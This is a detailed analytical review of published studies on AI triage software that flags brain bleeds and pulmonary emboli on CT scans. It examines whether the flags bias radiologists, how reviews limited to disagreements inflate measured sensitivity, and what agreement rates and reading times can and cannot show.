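The false positives that the researchers counted must therefore be almost entirely on scans that the software had not flagged. On those scans, a radiologist reported a bleed that the reviewers did not see. A flag can't have caused those reports, and false reassurance from the absence of one would have made them rarer.

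Radiologists who knew that software was also checking for blood may have become more willing to report faint densities on any scan, which would mean a lower decision threshold. Or the change may be unrelated to the software. A new training year usually starts in American hospitals on 1 July, just after phase 1 ended, and trainees probably drafted some of these reports.

Many commission errors could have gone uncounted. Weissflog and colleagues report a sensitivity of 87.8% for the software alone and a specificity of 94.3%, and that specificity would mean about 280 false flags in phase 2. If the radiologists had accepted one in ten of them, they would have made 28 commission errors, and about 25 of those would have been counted as correct. There is no evidence that they did, and radiologists may easily recognise most causes of false flags on head scans, but the published specificity can't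 rule it out.

Radiologists who copy the software disagree with it less, so the disagreement rate in each phase would help show whether they did. The accuracy figures imply about 276 disagreements in phase 1, or 7.4% of scans. Weissflog and colleagues mention 447 disagreements without saying whether that count covers both phases or only phase 2. If it covers both, the rate fell below 3% in phase 2, which would suggest that the radiologists were following the software or that an update had greatly improved it. If it covers only phase 2, the rate was 7.2%, and showing the results hardly changed how often the radiologists agreed with them. That rate is close to the one in phase 1, which makes it more plausible that the count covers only phase 2 but doesn't prove it.

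### Suspected clots, scored twice

The Alabama researchers scored the suspected-embolism scans twice, and the results depended heavily on the reference standard. For the 2022 conference, a chest radiologist re-read only the scans on which the report and the software disagreed. By that count, radiologists missed 3 clots in phase 1 and 1 in phase 2, although phase 2 had twice as many scans. Rothenberg and colleagues concluded that the miss rate was significantly lower with the software (P = .037).

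The advantage was no longer significant when the team published the full study in *Radiology* in October 2023. Hall (2023), in *Study Shows Mixed Results with AI Software for PE Detection*, reports that the radiologists missed 12.3% of clots without the software's help and 6.1% with it, or 9 and 10 clots respectively. AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?* gives a P value of .11 for that difference and .15 for the rise in accuracy from 97.6% to 98.6%. Specificity was 99.3% without the software and 99.5% with it, so there is no sign in these figures that the flags led radiologists to report clots that weren't there.

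The conference review had already covered every disagreement, so the 15 additional misses were presumably on scans where neither the radiologist nor the software had found a clot. Reviewing only disagreements overstates sensitivity most when the flags are visible, because radiologists who see them will report most of the clots the software finds, and the clots they still miss are mainly ones it misses too. Reviewers never see those clots, so the aided radiologists look almost perfect. The head scan study used nearly the same method, so its sensitivity figures were also biased in favour of the flags, yet they showed no significant gain.

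The additional misses also allow a rough test of whether the lack of a flag falsely reassured radiologists. With the flags hidden, radiologists missed about 6 of the 73 clots that the software missed, or 8%. With the flags shown, they missed about 9 of 163, or 6%. That share should have risen if the lack of a flag had made them search less carefully. The comparison therefore shows no sign of false reassurance, but the counts are tiny, and the calculation assumes that the two reviews agreed about the scans they both covered. It is still the nearest thing to direct evidence on this question in the Alabama studies.

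The data are compatible with anything from a cut of nearly 80% in the share of clots missed to a modest increase, so a P value of .11 doesn't mean that the flag did nothing. The software cut the average wait for scans with a clot from 21.5 to 11.3 minutes. At least some flags must therefore have reached the radiologists before they opened the scan, early enough that the flags could have anchored their reading.

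### Clots that nobody was looking for

The study of incidental clots covered 4,649 chest and abdominal CT scans. Diagnostic Imaging reports that sensitivity rose from 80.0% to 96.2%, or from 16 of 20 clots with the flags hidden to 50 of 52 with the flags shown. Specificity was about 99.9% in both phases. (Diagnostic Imaging prints 99.1% for phase 1, but that would mean 13 false positives, and the positive predictive value in the same article, 94.1%, allows only one.)

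The improvement is statistically significant but depends on very few scans. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a P value of about .047, and one more missed clot in phase 2 would have raised it to about .09.

Reviewers re-read every scan that had a positive report or a software flag. Unlike the review in the head scan study, this one covered all the flags that the radiologists had accepted, so it had a good chance of finding a commission error. Radiologists reported 54 clots in phase 2, of which 4 were false positives, compared with 1 of 17 in phase 1. Even if flags caused all 4, the rate would be only one commission error per 800 scans.

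The 96.2%, however, is a share of only the clots that the radiologist or the software found, so it leaves out any that both missed. *Incidental pulmonary embolism in abdominal CT* (Wiklund and Medson, 2024) shows how far such a figure can be from the true sensitivity. After three Swedish hospitals had installed Aidoc's software, one of the researchers re-read 874 randomly chosen abdominal scans and found 15 clots. The software had flagged 6 of them. Radiologists had reported 5 of those 6 and none of the other 9. A review of only the scans that the report or the software had called positive would have put the radiologists' sensitivity at 83%, when it was really 33%.

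False reassurance probably doesn't explain why the Swedish radiologists reported none of the nine unflagged clots. Before the software arrived, they reported a clot on 0.12% of abdominal scans, and the re-reading suggests that about 1.7% contained one. At that detection rate, they would have found fewer than one of the nine on average without the software.

Flags helped a lot here and little with brain bleeds, perhaps because radiologists tend to miss the two for different reasons. A radiologist can miss a clot by not examining the artery closely, or by examining it and failing to recognise the clot. An abdominal scan shows only the lower part of the lungs, and a radiologist looking for a bowel obstruction has little reason to follow every artery there. A flag gives them a reason to look, and the clot may then be obvious. On a head scan after a fall, the radiologist is already searching for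 blood. A bleed they miss is more likely to be one they looked at and misjudged, and a flag helps less with that kind of error.

The software's errors on incidental clots are also more likely to be independent of the radiologist's. The software checks the lung arteries whatever the reason for the scan, so it can catch even obvious clots that a radiologist missed because their attention was elsewhere. With brain bleeds, the software and the radiologist are more likely to miss the same faint ones, as Aidoc's software and the residents did in Geneva.

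There is also more room for improvement with clots than with bleeds. Without the flags, the Alabama radiologists missed 1.4% of the recorded bleeds, 12% of the clots on scans for suspected embolism and 20% of the incidental clots. Even a perfect flag could have raised the measured sensitivity for bleeds by only 1.4 percentage points. In the suspected embolism study, the gain was clearest for clots that the researchers classed as clinically insignificant, where the miss rate fell from 33% to 14% (P = .04). This result is weak evidence because it was one of several comparisons, but it fits the idea that flags help most with findings that radiologists tend to overlook.

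An Aidoc vice-president offered a similar defense of the company's software in Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, arguing that AI often serves as a safety net for rare cases and that nobody should expect a dramatic improvement in overall accuracy over a short period. The head scan study recorded too few misses to settle this, with 10 in one phase and 15 in the other. Given those counts, the flag could have prevented more than half of the misses or increased them by three-quarters.

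Some of the improvement with incidental clots in Alabama may have come from radiologists checking the lung arteries more carefully, even on scans without a flag. O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues (2026), in *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, found that the share of scans with a reported incidental clot rose from 0.35% to 0.63% after a Dublin hospital installed Aidoc's software. The software had flagged only 21 of the 35 clots reported in the later period. The researchers suggest that installing it may also have made radiologists more vigilant about the lung arteries in general.

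### What else changed between the phases

All three studies compare one period with another, so other changes between the periods could have contributed to the differences. According to Hall, the researchers acknowledged that staff changes and software updates during the three-month gap could have affected the suspected embolism results. In the incidental embolism study, they named staffing and fluctuating patient loads as possible influences. The share of head scans with a bleed rose from 19.8% to 21.9% (P = .01), a small change that suggests a somewhat different mix of patients. Hiding the flags on a random half of the scans during the same weeks would have removed most of these problems.

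Some of the head scans were follow-ups. A flag adds little when the radiologist already knows about a bleed from an earlier scan, so a large number of these scans could hide an effect on new bleeds. Savage and colleagues therefore analysed initial and follow-up scans separately, and found no significant difference between the phases in either group. They also found none when they analysed neuroradiologists and emergency radiologists separately. Both groups of radiologists were already very accurate, which the researchers suggested as one reason they didn't improve. A general radiologist covering a small hospital at night might benefit more from the flags, or be more easily misled by them.

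The department's widget was separate from the worklist. The researchers thought this might have slowed reporting, and reports on head scans with a bleed took about as long with the flags (149.9 minutes on average) as without them (147.1). The similar times are partly an advantage for a study of bias, because they suggest that the visibility of the flag changed much more than the timing of the reports. But radiologists can ignore a separate widget more easily than a mark in the worklist, so a flag in the worklist could affect diagnosis more strongly.

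None of the three studies reports separate results for the scans the software got wrong, although the department's records should make this possible. In phase 1, when the radiologists couldn't see the flags, the software wrongly flagged about 170 clean head scans. Blinded reviewers could re-read every flagged scan from both phases, including those on which the radiologist agreed with the software. They could then compare how often radiologists reported a bleed on a falsely flagged scan when the flag was hidden and when it was visible.

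## Pulmonary embolism flags in two hospital networks

Two larger American studies followed radiologists who used pulmonary embolism software in their ordinary work. Together they cover about 86,000 scans that both the software and a radiologist assessed, more than five times as many as the three Alabama studies combined. But neither network temporarily hid the software's results to see what radiologists would report without them, so the studies mostly measure how often radiologists and the software agreed.

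Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used records from a large academic health system that installed FDA-cleared software at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The data cover 117,063 scans for suspected embolism and 389 radiologists. Radiologists read 54,150 of the scans before their site had the software and about 62,900 afterwards. The researchers could match 53,880 of the later scans to a software result. In the other study, from the Northwell Health network in New York, experts re-read the scans on which the radiologist and the software had disagreed.

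### Alerts that arrive during the reading

For the median radiologist in the first network, 99.7% of the orange alerts, each with a preview of the key image, arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan. The FDA clears the software to change the order in which scans are read. These alerts arrived too late to do that, but they could still influence the diagnosis.

Radiologists usually started their report as soon as they opened the scan and signed it about 15 minutes later. The median time from the alert to the signature was about 9 minutes, so the typical alert seems to have appeared five or six minutes into the reading, although subtracting medians gives only an estimate. Most radiologists would have formed a first impression by then, so deferring to the alert is a likelier risk than anchoring on it.

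The 99.7% figure warrants some caution. It is based on notifications to 148 radiologists, who received an average of 702 each. The total, about 104,000, exceeds the number of embolism scans in the whole period with the software, so it must include repeat notifications or notifications about something else. Some of the late notifications may have followed an earlier alert about the same scan.

The time from order to diagnosis also provides no evidence that the software moved positive scans forward. Before the software was introduced, scans on which the radiologist reported a clot took 3.23 hours on average, 23 minutes less than scans without a reported clot. Afterwards they took 3.61 hours, only 7 minutes less. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the time for positive scans rose because radiologists spent longer on flagged findings. That can't be the main reason, because this 23-minute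 increase is longer than radiologists typically took to write and sign the whole report. The share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75% over the same period, so a lot besides the software was changing.

Alerts come earlier in some hospitals. Xi, Long and colleagues (2025) studied 30,348 scans from a university hospital and a safety-net hospital in *Long-term Real-world Performance of a Pulmonary Embolism Detection and Re-prioritization Algorithm*. The software's result arrived before the radiologist began dictating in 87% of cases and before the dictation ended in 95%, so a flag could easily anchor a reading at these hospitals. In the remaining 5%, about 1,500 scans, the result came too late to influence what the radiologist dictated. Comparing radiologists' accuracy on those scans with their accuracy on the rest would be a simple but imperfect test of the flag's influence,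 since a late result may mean that the radiologist read an easy scan unusually quickly.

### Agreement with negative results

Radiologists in the first network agreed with 83.7% of positive flags and 98.2% of negative results. (The figures of 84% and 97% that the researchers emphasise are averages across radiologists, which give someone who read five scans as much weight as someone who read a thousand.)

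The gap between the two rates could arise even if radiologists trusted negative results no more than positive ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scans contain a clot, and that the software has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98%. These values are guesses, but they produce flags on 10.3% of scans, close to the 10.7% in this network's data. The software then flags 85 scans with a clot and 18 without, and leaves unflagged 15 with a clot and 882 without. The table gives the agreement rates of five imaginary readers for these scans.

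| Reader | Agrees with flags | Agrees with negative results | Clots missed | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, never sees the output | 82.5% | 98.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Never sees the output, misses 10% of clots, overcalls 1% of clean scans | 74.4% | 97.5% | 10 | 9 |
| Always right, except for missing 8 of the 15 unflagged clots | 82.5% | 99.2% | 8 | 0 |
| Copies the software | 100% | 100% | 15 | 18 |
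| Reports no clot on any scan | 0% | 100% | 100 | 0 |

The first reader comes within about a percentage point of both real agreement rates without seeing the software's output. Other combinations of accuracy and influence would fit as well, so this doesn't mean the real radiologists were always right or that they ignored the alerts.

The third reader is more worrying. This person overlooks about half of the clots that the software missed, consistent with severe false reassurance, and so misses 8% of all clots. Yet agreement with negative results rises by less than one percentage point, which a hospital tracking this rate would probably attribute to noise.

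Radiologists also agree with nearly all of an algorithm's negative results when they have not seen them. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* ran a commercial algorithm on 3,316 scans from 2018 to 2020 and compared its output with the existing radiology reports. The published error counts imply that the radiologists, who had almost certainly not seen the output, agreed with 98.8% of its negative results and 91% of its positive ones. Both rates are higher than in the network where radiologists saw the alerts on screen. The two studies had different patients and possibly different software, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that high agreement can occur without the software influencing the radiologist.

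### Why radiologists rejected fewer flags

Radiologists in the first network rejected nearly 30% of positive flags in the first year and 12% to 13% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They kept reporting a clot on 2% to 3% of the scans that the AI had marked negative. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that learning, growing deference or fear of lawsuits may explain the fall in rejections.

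Even if the radiologists were learning, they may not have been judging well at first. Readers in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave AI too little weight, so greater acceptance could correct a similar mistake here, or it could lead the radiologists to give AI too much weight.

The flags may also have become more accurate. According to the paper, the platform's core functionality stayed the same while its interface improved, with closer links to the queue and the image viewer. But developers often adjust their algorithms, and a modest gain in specificity would remove many of the flags that radiologists used to reject.

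The diagnosis rate offers a rough test of why radiologists rejected fewer flags. The software flagged 10.7% of scans. If radiologists had gone from rejecting 30% of the same flags to rejecting 12%, they would have reported clots on an extra 1.9% of all scans, about one more diagnosis for every five they were already making. Learning, deference or legal caution would each cause this rise, because radiologists would be accepting flags they once dismissed, but a drop in the software's false flags would not.

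Radiologists diagnosed an embolism on 10.11% of scans before the software and 10.25% after it. The researchers saw no discernible change in the monthly rate during or after the rollout. This is some evidence that the flags improved, but it isn't decisive because the monthly rate varies between 7% and 14%, which could hide a gradual rise of one or two points. The first-year rejection rate is also a simple average across the sites that had the software at the time, so sites that joined in 2020 or later could have changed it. Yearly counts of flags per 100 scans would help a lot, because a fall in that number while diagnoses held steady would mean the flags had changed more than the radiologists had.

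The diagnosis rate stayed nearly constant, so a large net effect on diagnosis is unlikely. Allowing for chance, the change was between a fall of 0.2 percentage points and a rise of 0.5. But the rate would also stay the same if the flags led radiologists to find 100 clots they would otherwise have missed and the grey indicators on scans with negative results led them to overlook 100 others. The patients changed too, with many more coming from emergency departments, which could have affected the rate.

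Disagreement also fell at Northwell. *Sociodemographic Disparities in Diagnostic Discordance Between Radiologists and a Commercial AI Algorithm*, a 2026 conference abstract by Williams, Gandomi and colleagues, covers 29,492 of the network's scans from June 2021 to February 2023. The odds that the radiologist and the software disagreed fell by 8% per quarter, or roughly 40% over the period, after adjustment for patient characteristics and clinical setting. The same explanations could apply here, and the trend alone can't distinguish between them.

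Williams and colleagues also found that the software and the radiologist disagreed more often on scans of Black patients and of patients over 65, and they describe this as a disparity in the algorithm's performance. It may be one, but a disagreement doesn't show whether the software or the radiologist was wrong, and the two would also disagree more often about patients whose scans are harder to read.

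### Differences between radiologists

Radiologists rejected 15.4% of flags on night shifts and 18.5% on day shifts. The rate would be lower at night if radiologists deferred to the software when they were tired, but the difference could be due to chance (P = .12).

Individual radiologists seem to differ much more. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that by the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected none of the flags, while the radiologist at the 95th percentile rejected about 50%. This difference could mean that radiologists who accept nearly every flag trust the software too much, or that those who reject half trust it too little.

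Many of these radiologists saw very few flags, however. Those in the second-lowest quarter by volume read about 40 scans each, or about four flags over the whole period at the usual flag rate. If every radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting any given flag, half of those with four flags would reject none, and one in eight would reject at least two. So a good part of the reported spread would appear even if all the radiologists behaved identically. Radiologists in the busiest quarter saw about 100 flags each, so a wide spread among them would be much better evidence of different attitudes.

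Women radiologists rejected 11.6% of flags on average and men 18.0% (P = .037). Rejection rates did not clearly differ by experience or number of scans read. The difference between women and men comes from one of several comparisons and gives each radiologist equal weight, so it could easily be due to chance.

The software's log also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the key image in an alert. Radiologists in the lowest quartile did this for 8% of alerts and rejected 19% of flags. Those in the third quartile did it for 26% of alerts and rejected 9% of flags, while those in the highest quartile did it for 45% and rejected 19%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the lowest group bypasses the alerts and relies on its own judgement, while the highest group examines the software's evidence and finds reasons to reject it.

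That is plausible, but radiologists may also open the preview because a flag already looks doubtful. Those who happened to receive more doubtful flags would then both hover more and reject more. Hovering is also a poor measure of exposure, since a radiologist who never opens the preview has still seen the orange alert. Whether rejecting a flag is good or bad depends on whether there was a clot, which the log doesn't record.

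### What the next scan showed

Follow-up scans provide little evidence of whether the radiologist or the software was right when they disagreed, because few involved such cases. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan went through the software, 1,375 had another within 30 days. The published percentages imply that, on the first scan, only the radiologist had reported a clot in about 48 of these 1,375 patients, and the radiologist had rejected the software's flag in about 26.

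| First scan | Patients | Second scan: both negative | Second scan: both positive | Second scan: radiologist alone positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone positive | 48 | 26 | 7 | 15 |
| Software alone positive | 26 | 17 | 8 | 1 |

Treated clots often dissolve, so the 26 clean follow-up scans in the first row don't show that the radiologists had reported clots that weren't there. Even among patients whose clot both the radiologist and the software had reported on the first scan, both reported one again on the follow-up in only 36% of cases.

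Eight patients in the second row later had an agreed clot. The radiologist may have wrongly dismissed a correct flag, or the clot may have formed between scans. Doctors tend to re-scan the patients they are still worried about, so these 26 are a poor guide to the more than 900 rejected flags in the data. None of the 26 had a second flag that the radiologist again rejected, probably because many false flags come from something specific to one scan, such as movement or badly timed dye.

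The researchers describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but their table shows that deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients, a difference about five times its standard error. The Covid pandemic and the larger share of emergency patients are much more likely causes than the software, but these figures still can't be used to show that the flags did no harm.

### Northwell's review of disagreements

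According to Carey, in *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, Northwell ran Aidoc's embolism software routinely on scans from its 19 hospitals and 20 imaging centres from September 2021 to February 2023. The software showed radiologists a heat map of suspected clots. Radiologists had to record in a required field of each report whether they had found an embolism, and the researchers checked these entries with a program that analysed the text. Unlike the first network, Northwell had an expert decide who was right when the radiologist and the software disagreed. It then corrected the patient's report if necessary.

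A team led by radiologist Shlomit Goldberg-Stein published the results in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2026. Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, reports that radiologists agreed with 93.75% of positive flags and 98.18% of negative results. The experts sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of the disagreements. The software alone found 26 emboli, and the radiologists alone found 483. These figures allow an approximate breakdown of the 32,501 scans.

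| Software | Radiologist | Scans | What the experts decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Clot | 2,700 | No review |
| Flag | No clot | 180 | 26 clots, 154 false flags |
| No flag | Clot | 538 | 483 clots, 55 false reports |
| No flag | No clot | 29,083 | No review |

Radiologists did not always defer to the software. They reported 483 clots, 15% of the known total, on scans it had left unflagged, and they dismissed 154 false flags. These counts cover only the software errors that radiologists corrected, so calculating how often they do so would also require the number of errors they accepted.

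### The errors that both made

Northwell's experts re-read only the 2.2% of scans on which the radiologist and the software disagreed. Every error the two shared, including any the radiologist made by copying the software, therefore counted as a correct diagnosis. The Alabama head scan study had the same weakness but reduced it by also reviewing a 10% sample of the scans on which radiologist and software agreed.

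Iversen quotes Goldberg-Stein as saying "AI-informed radiologists achieved a sensitivity of 99.2%." That is 3,183 of 3,209 known clots. The software had flagged all 26 of the missed clots, because an unflagged clot was counted only if a radiologist reported it. In effect, the method assumes that radiologists found every clot the software missed.

Radiologists are very unlikely to have found every clot the software missed, because those clots are probably harder to find than average and radiologists get no alert for them. If the 483 unflagged clots that radiologists reported were 90% of all those the software missed, the radiologists missed another 54 and their sensitivity was 97.6%. If they reported 80%, they missed another 121 and their sensitivity was 95.6%. If they reported two-thirds, their sensitivity was 92.2%.

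In Alabama, the aided radiologists' measured sensitivity for suspected embolism fell from about 99% to 94% between the disagreements-only review and the final publication.

The review also can't show how many false flags the radiologists accepted. They rejected 154, which could be all the false flags the software produced. But the software could also have produced 308, of which the radiologists accepted half. Then the table's 2,700 agreed clots would include 154 that didn't exist, each counted as a success for both the radiologist and the software.

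The bias in this method grows as radiologists defer more to the software. If every radiologist at Northwell had signed off on the software's answer without looking at the images, there would have been no disagreements for the experts to review. By this method, the radiologists and the software would both have had a sensitivity and specificity of 100%.

This doesn't show that the radiologists were copying the software. They would have missed some of the same faint clots without it, and the study had no comparison period with the output hidden. According to Carey, when Goldberg-Stein presented the early results in December 2024, she said that the study was not one of diagnostic accuracy and that it couldn't fully measure the AI's influence because the radiologists had seen its output.

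Re-reading some of the agreed negatives would at least give a realistic sensitivity, but it would take a lot of work because shared misses are rare. If there were 121 shared misses, a random sample of 1,000 agreed negatives would contain about four. Reviewers would probably find more by concentrating on scans the software had scored just below its threshold, but they would then have to correct for that selection.

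### Reference standards that depend on the software

Northwell's experts at least gave an independent opinion on the disagreements. Xi and colleagues measured the software's accuracy against the radiology reports, which they treated as correct even though the software's results had usually arrived before the radiologist finished dictating. They found a lower sensitivity than earlier studies had and thought the software might be missing too many clots. If radiologists overlooked clots because the software had not flagged them, the true sensitivity may be even lower.

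Radiologists took longest to read the scans on which they reported a clot and the software did not. The missing flag may have made them check again, but small clots could also explain the extra time, because they take longer to assess and software is likely to miss them.

A better reference standard has several radiologists read every scan. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* describes how two senior radiologists independently reviewed each case after a third had issued the original report, so they could catch an error even when the software and the original report agreed. But a disagreement between the software and the radiologists also sent a case to a consensus discussion, so the software still influenced which diagnoses the panel reconsidered. The researchers excluded cases that the panel couldn't settle. Removing the hardest scans tends to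 raise measured accuracy, and those may be the scans on which a flag has the most influence.

An experiment with knee X-rays shows how much borderline cases can matter. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 images, once with a deliberately imperfect AI classifier and once without, four weeks apart. Scored against the labels in the public repository that supplied the images, the students were 65.3% accurate with the AI and 60.4% accurate without it (P = .002).

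A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the same images without seeing the labels or the AI's answers. They judged 23 of the 50 images indeterminate. On the other 27, the students scored 78.4% without the AI and 80.8% with it, which was not a statistically significant difference in the main analysis (P = .18). Baltay and colleagues also found no significant benefit when they kept all 50 images and counted the indeterminate ones as all healthy or all diseased.

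The students committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, so the researchers could see which answers it changed. Students revised 243 of their 2,550 answers. Measured against the repository's labels, accuracy rose by 7.7 percentage points on the indeterminate images and by 2.5 points on the rest. So most of the apparent benefit came from images that the panel couldn't classify, where the AI moved the students toward the labels of the repository it had been trained on.

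The study shows that the same readings can make AI look clearly helpful or barely helpful, depending on who decides the uncertain cases. It doesn't show that AI-assisted labels corrupt a reference standard, since nobody used the students' answers as one. Baltay and colleagues also looked for errors that the classifier shared with the repository's labels and found no sign of a common bias in these images. Their panel members often disagreed with one another, so the panel's grades may be no closer to the truth than the repository's. The students had no medical training, and radiologists might be harder to sway.

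Small clots at the edge of the lungs can be uncertain in much the same way. Northwell's radiologists could see the software's flags but still missed some clots that it found. In the 2024 conference presentation, they missed about 94, or 3% of the known clots, and the software was right in 23% of the disagreements. In the published study of what appear to be the same 32,501 scans, they missed 26, or 0.8%, and the software was right in 11.3% of the disagreements. It isn't clear why the results changed.

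## Brain bleed flags in a national teleradiology service

Radiologists at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), who read head scans for distant hospitals, rejected nearly four in five brain bleed flags, whereas radiologists in the two embolism networks accepted most of the software's flags. VA researchers also timed the readings and surveyed the radiologists, which gives some idea of how a flag affects a reading even when the radiologist rejects it.

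### An overlay that appears during the reading

The VA's National Teleradiology Program employs about 300 radiologists, who serve 130 facilities around the clock from home or reading centres. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Veterans Health Administration's National Teleradiology Program* (2025), they completed 1,096,229 urgent studies in fiscal year 2024, more than three times as many as ten years earlier. The service is supposed to return each urgent report within an hour, but it missed its turnaround goals that year.

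For head scans, the service used CINA, a program from the French company Avicenna.ai. Weissflog and colleagues list CINA among the products cleared under FDA's code for triage software. At the VA, however, it worked much like detection software, because radiologists could view an overlay with its result while they interpreted the scan. Del Gaizo (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, calls it an "adjunctive diagnostic support tool" in routine use. FDA had listed that kind of use among the risks of triage software. CINA can also help prioritise scans, but three radiologists in Del Gaizo's survey suggested using it for prioritisation or routing, so it probably wasn't doing much of that at the VA.

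Seven of the 65 radiologists surveyed complained that the overlay was sometimes late or missing when they dictated their reports.

### Four false flags in five

VA researchers examined 61,704 consecutive head scans from January 2023 to February 2024 in *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024). The AI software returned an error on 3,383 of these, leaving 58,321 (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)*, 2024). The last row of the table covers scans from August 2021 to May 2022, before the service had the software.

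| Software | Radiologist's report | Scans | Mean reading time (min:s) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Bleed | 1,192 | 13:34 | 12:30 |
| Flag | No bleed | 4,464 | 9:40 | 8:07 |
| No flag | Bleed | 384 | 14:23 | 13:35 |
| No flag | No bleed | 52,281 | 8:38 | 6:53 |
| Not installed | No bleed | 49,007 | 8:25 | 6:48 |

Radiologists reported a bleed on 1,576 of the 58,321 scans, a prevalence of 2.7%. The software had flagged 1,192 of those, a sensitivity of 75.6%. Its specificity was 92.1%. Of its 5,656 flags, 1,192 were correct, a positive predictive value of 21.1%. Of the 52,665 scans without a flag, 384 (0.7%) contained a bleed.

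Low prevalence explains much of this, since at a prevalence of 10% about half of the flags would have been correct. Carey's *Widget helps alleviate false-positive AI results for ICH* describes a hospital network where another program flagged 632 of 14,707 emergency scans in 2024, and 38% of those flags were false. The VA software's overall accuracy was 91.7%, lower than the 97.3% a program would have scored by never flagging anything.

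If 300 radiologists had shared these scans equally, each would have seen about 19 flags in 14 months, 15 of them false. Each would also have found one or two bleeds the software had missed. Some of the 300 may rarely read head scans, so the others would see more of both, but the ratio of flags to misses would not change. Radiologists therefore get regular practice in dismissing false flags but very little in catching the software's misses.

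The reference standard was again the report of a radiologist who could see the software's output, so any false flag the radiologist accepted counted as correct. Such errors could matter a lot where bleeds are rare and false flags are common. If radiologists had accepted 5% of the false flags, they would have reported about 235 bleeds that weren't there, or 15% of the bleeds in the table. That would have raised the reported prevalence from 2.3% to 2.7%, so a useful first check would be to compare the share of scans reported as positive before and after installation.

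Distrust could also lead radiologists to dismiss correct flags. If 1% of the dismissed flags were correct, radiologists missed about 45 bleeds that the software had found. At Northwell, about one dismissed embolism flag in seven was correct. The VA's flags were much less reliable, so its radiologists were probably right to dismiss a larger share, but the data can't show how often they were wrong.

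The VA's own quality checks suggest that serious errors are rare. In one year, reviewers had concerns about 63 of more than 32,000 readings of all kinds, or 0.19%. The VA Office of Inspector General compares this with an estimated error rate of 3% to 5% for imaging in general. The VA's rate may be lower because its radiologists are unusually accurate or because the colleagues who review their work are lenient.

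### What the extra minute means

Scans with a false flag took an average of 62 seconds longer to read than clean scans without a flag, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The radiologist probably sees the overlay, rechecks the flagged area and decides it is harmless. If so, the flag changes how the radiologist reads the scan, even though it doesn't change the final diagnosis.

But scans that trigger false flags differ from other scans without a bleed. Del Gaizo and colleagues link the false flags to artefacts, calcifications, strokes caused by blocked arteries, and changes after surgery. A radiologist would probably spend longer on many of these scans even without the software.

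The earlier scans don't settle whether false flags slow the reading. Suppose that the flag has no effect and that scans prone to false flags always take 62 seconds longer. Before the software, those scans would have taken 9:22 on average and other clean scans 8:20, for the recorded overall average of 8:25. If every reading then became 18 seconds slower because of staffing or a change in patients, the averages would be exactly those in the table. Running the software on the 49,007 earlier scans would give a much better comparison. It would probably flag about 3,900 of them, and the researchers could see how long radiologists took to read those scans without a flag.

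Some of the extra minute probably comes from the flag, since many of the radiologists surveyed complained about time spent on false alerts. But the extra minute isn't evidence that the flag changed anyone's diagnosis, because all 4,464 of these readings ended with a report of no bleed. If a radiologist had accepted a false flag and reported a bleed, the reading would have been counted among the correct detections in the table's first row instead.

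Radiologists took an average of 13 seconds longer to read scans without a flag than they had taken to read clean scans before the software was introduced, and the median rose by 5 seconds. This is some evidence against widespread skimming of unflagged scans. It is only a weak test of false reassurance, though, because a radiologist can look at a faint bleed for just as long and still dismiss it more readily when there is no flag.

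Radiologists took longest on bleeds the software had missed, averaging 49 seconds more than on bleeds it had flagged (P = .04). As in Xi and colleagues' embolism data, the extra time may reflect more checking or harder cases.

According to the VA study, slower readings might outweigh the software's benefits in a busy service where bleeds are rare. However, the total delay from false flags looks small. An extra 62 seconds on each of 4,464 scans adds up to 77 hours, or about 15 minutes for each of 300 radiologists over 14 months. The extra 13 seconds on each unflagged scan would add up to 189 hours, but it is much less clear that the software caused that delay. The study didn't measure how many bleeds the flags helped radiologists find, so we can't tell whether either delay was worthwhile.

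### Slightly faster readings at Emory

Reading times changed in the opposite direction at Emory University. In *Report Interpretation Times for Radiology Residents and Attendings Before and After Deployment*, Mansuri, Dapamede and colleagues compared the year before the hospital installed triage software for brain bleeds and embolism with the year after. They measured the time from opening the report to signing it or, for residents, to finishing the preliminary version.

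| Median interpretation time | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attendings, head CT | 194 s | 183 s |
| Residents, head CT | 282 s | 271 s |
| Attendings, embolism CT | 352 s | 342 s |
| Residents, embolism CT | 391 s | 374 s |

All four reductions were statistically significant, but they were only 3% to 6%. Residents and attendings both saved about 11 seconds on head scans, although less experienced readers might be expected to rely on the software more. The two periods cover the same calendar months, so the yearly arrival of new trainees shouldn't distort the comparison, but other changes in staff or patients could.

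Mansuri and colleagues did not separate flagged scans from unflagged ones. Most scans in such a department are unflagged, so the medians mainly describe those. If the software did make readings faster, radiologists probably saved the time on scans where it had found nothing, which is also where false reassurance would occur. The times alone can't show whether radiologists were spared needless checking or searched less carefully.

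### What the VA radiologists said

Del Gaizo's anonymous survey had 65 respondents, 23 of them neuroradiologists. If all of the service's roughly 300 radiologists could have responded, about a fifth responded. Of the 65, 12 agreed that false flags were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and 19 would recommend keeping the software.

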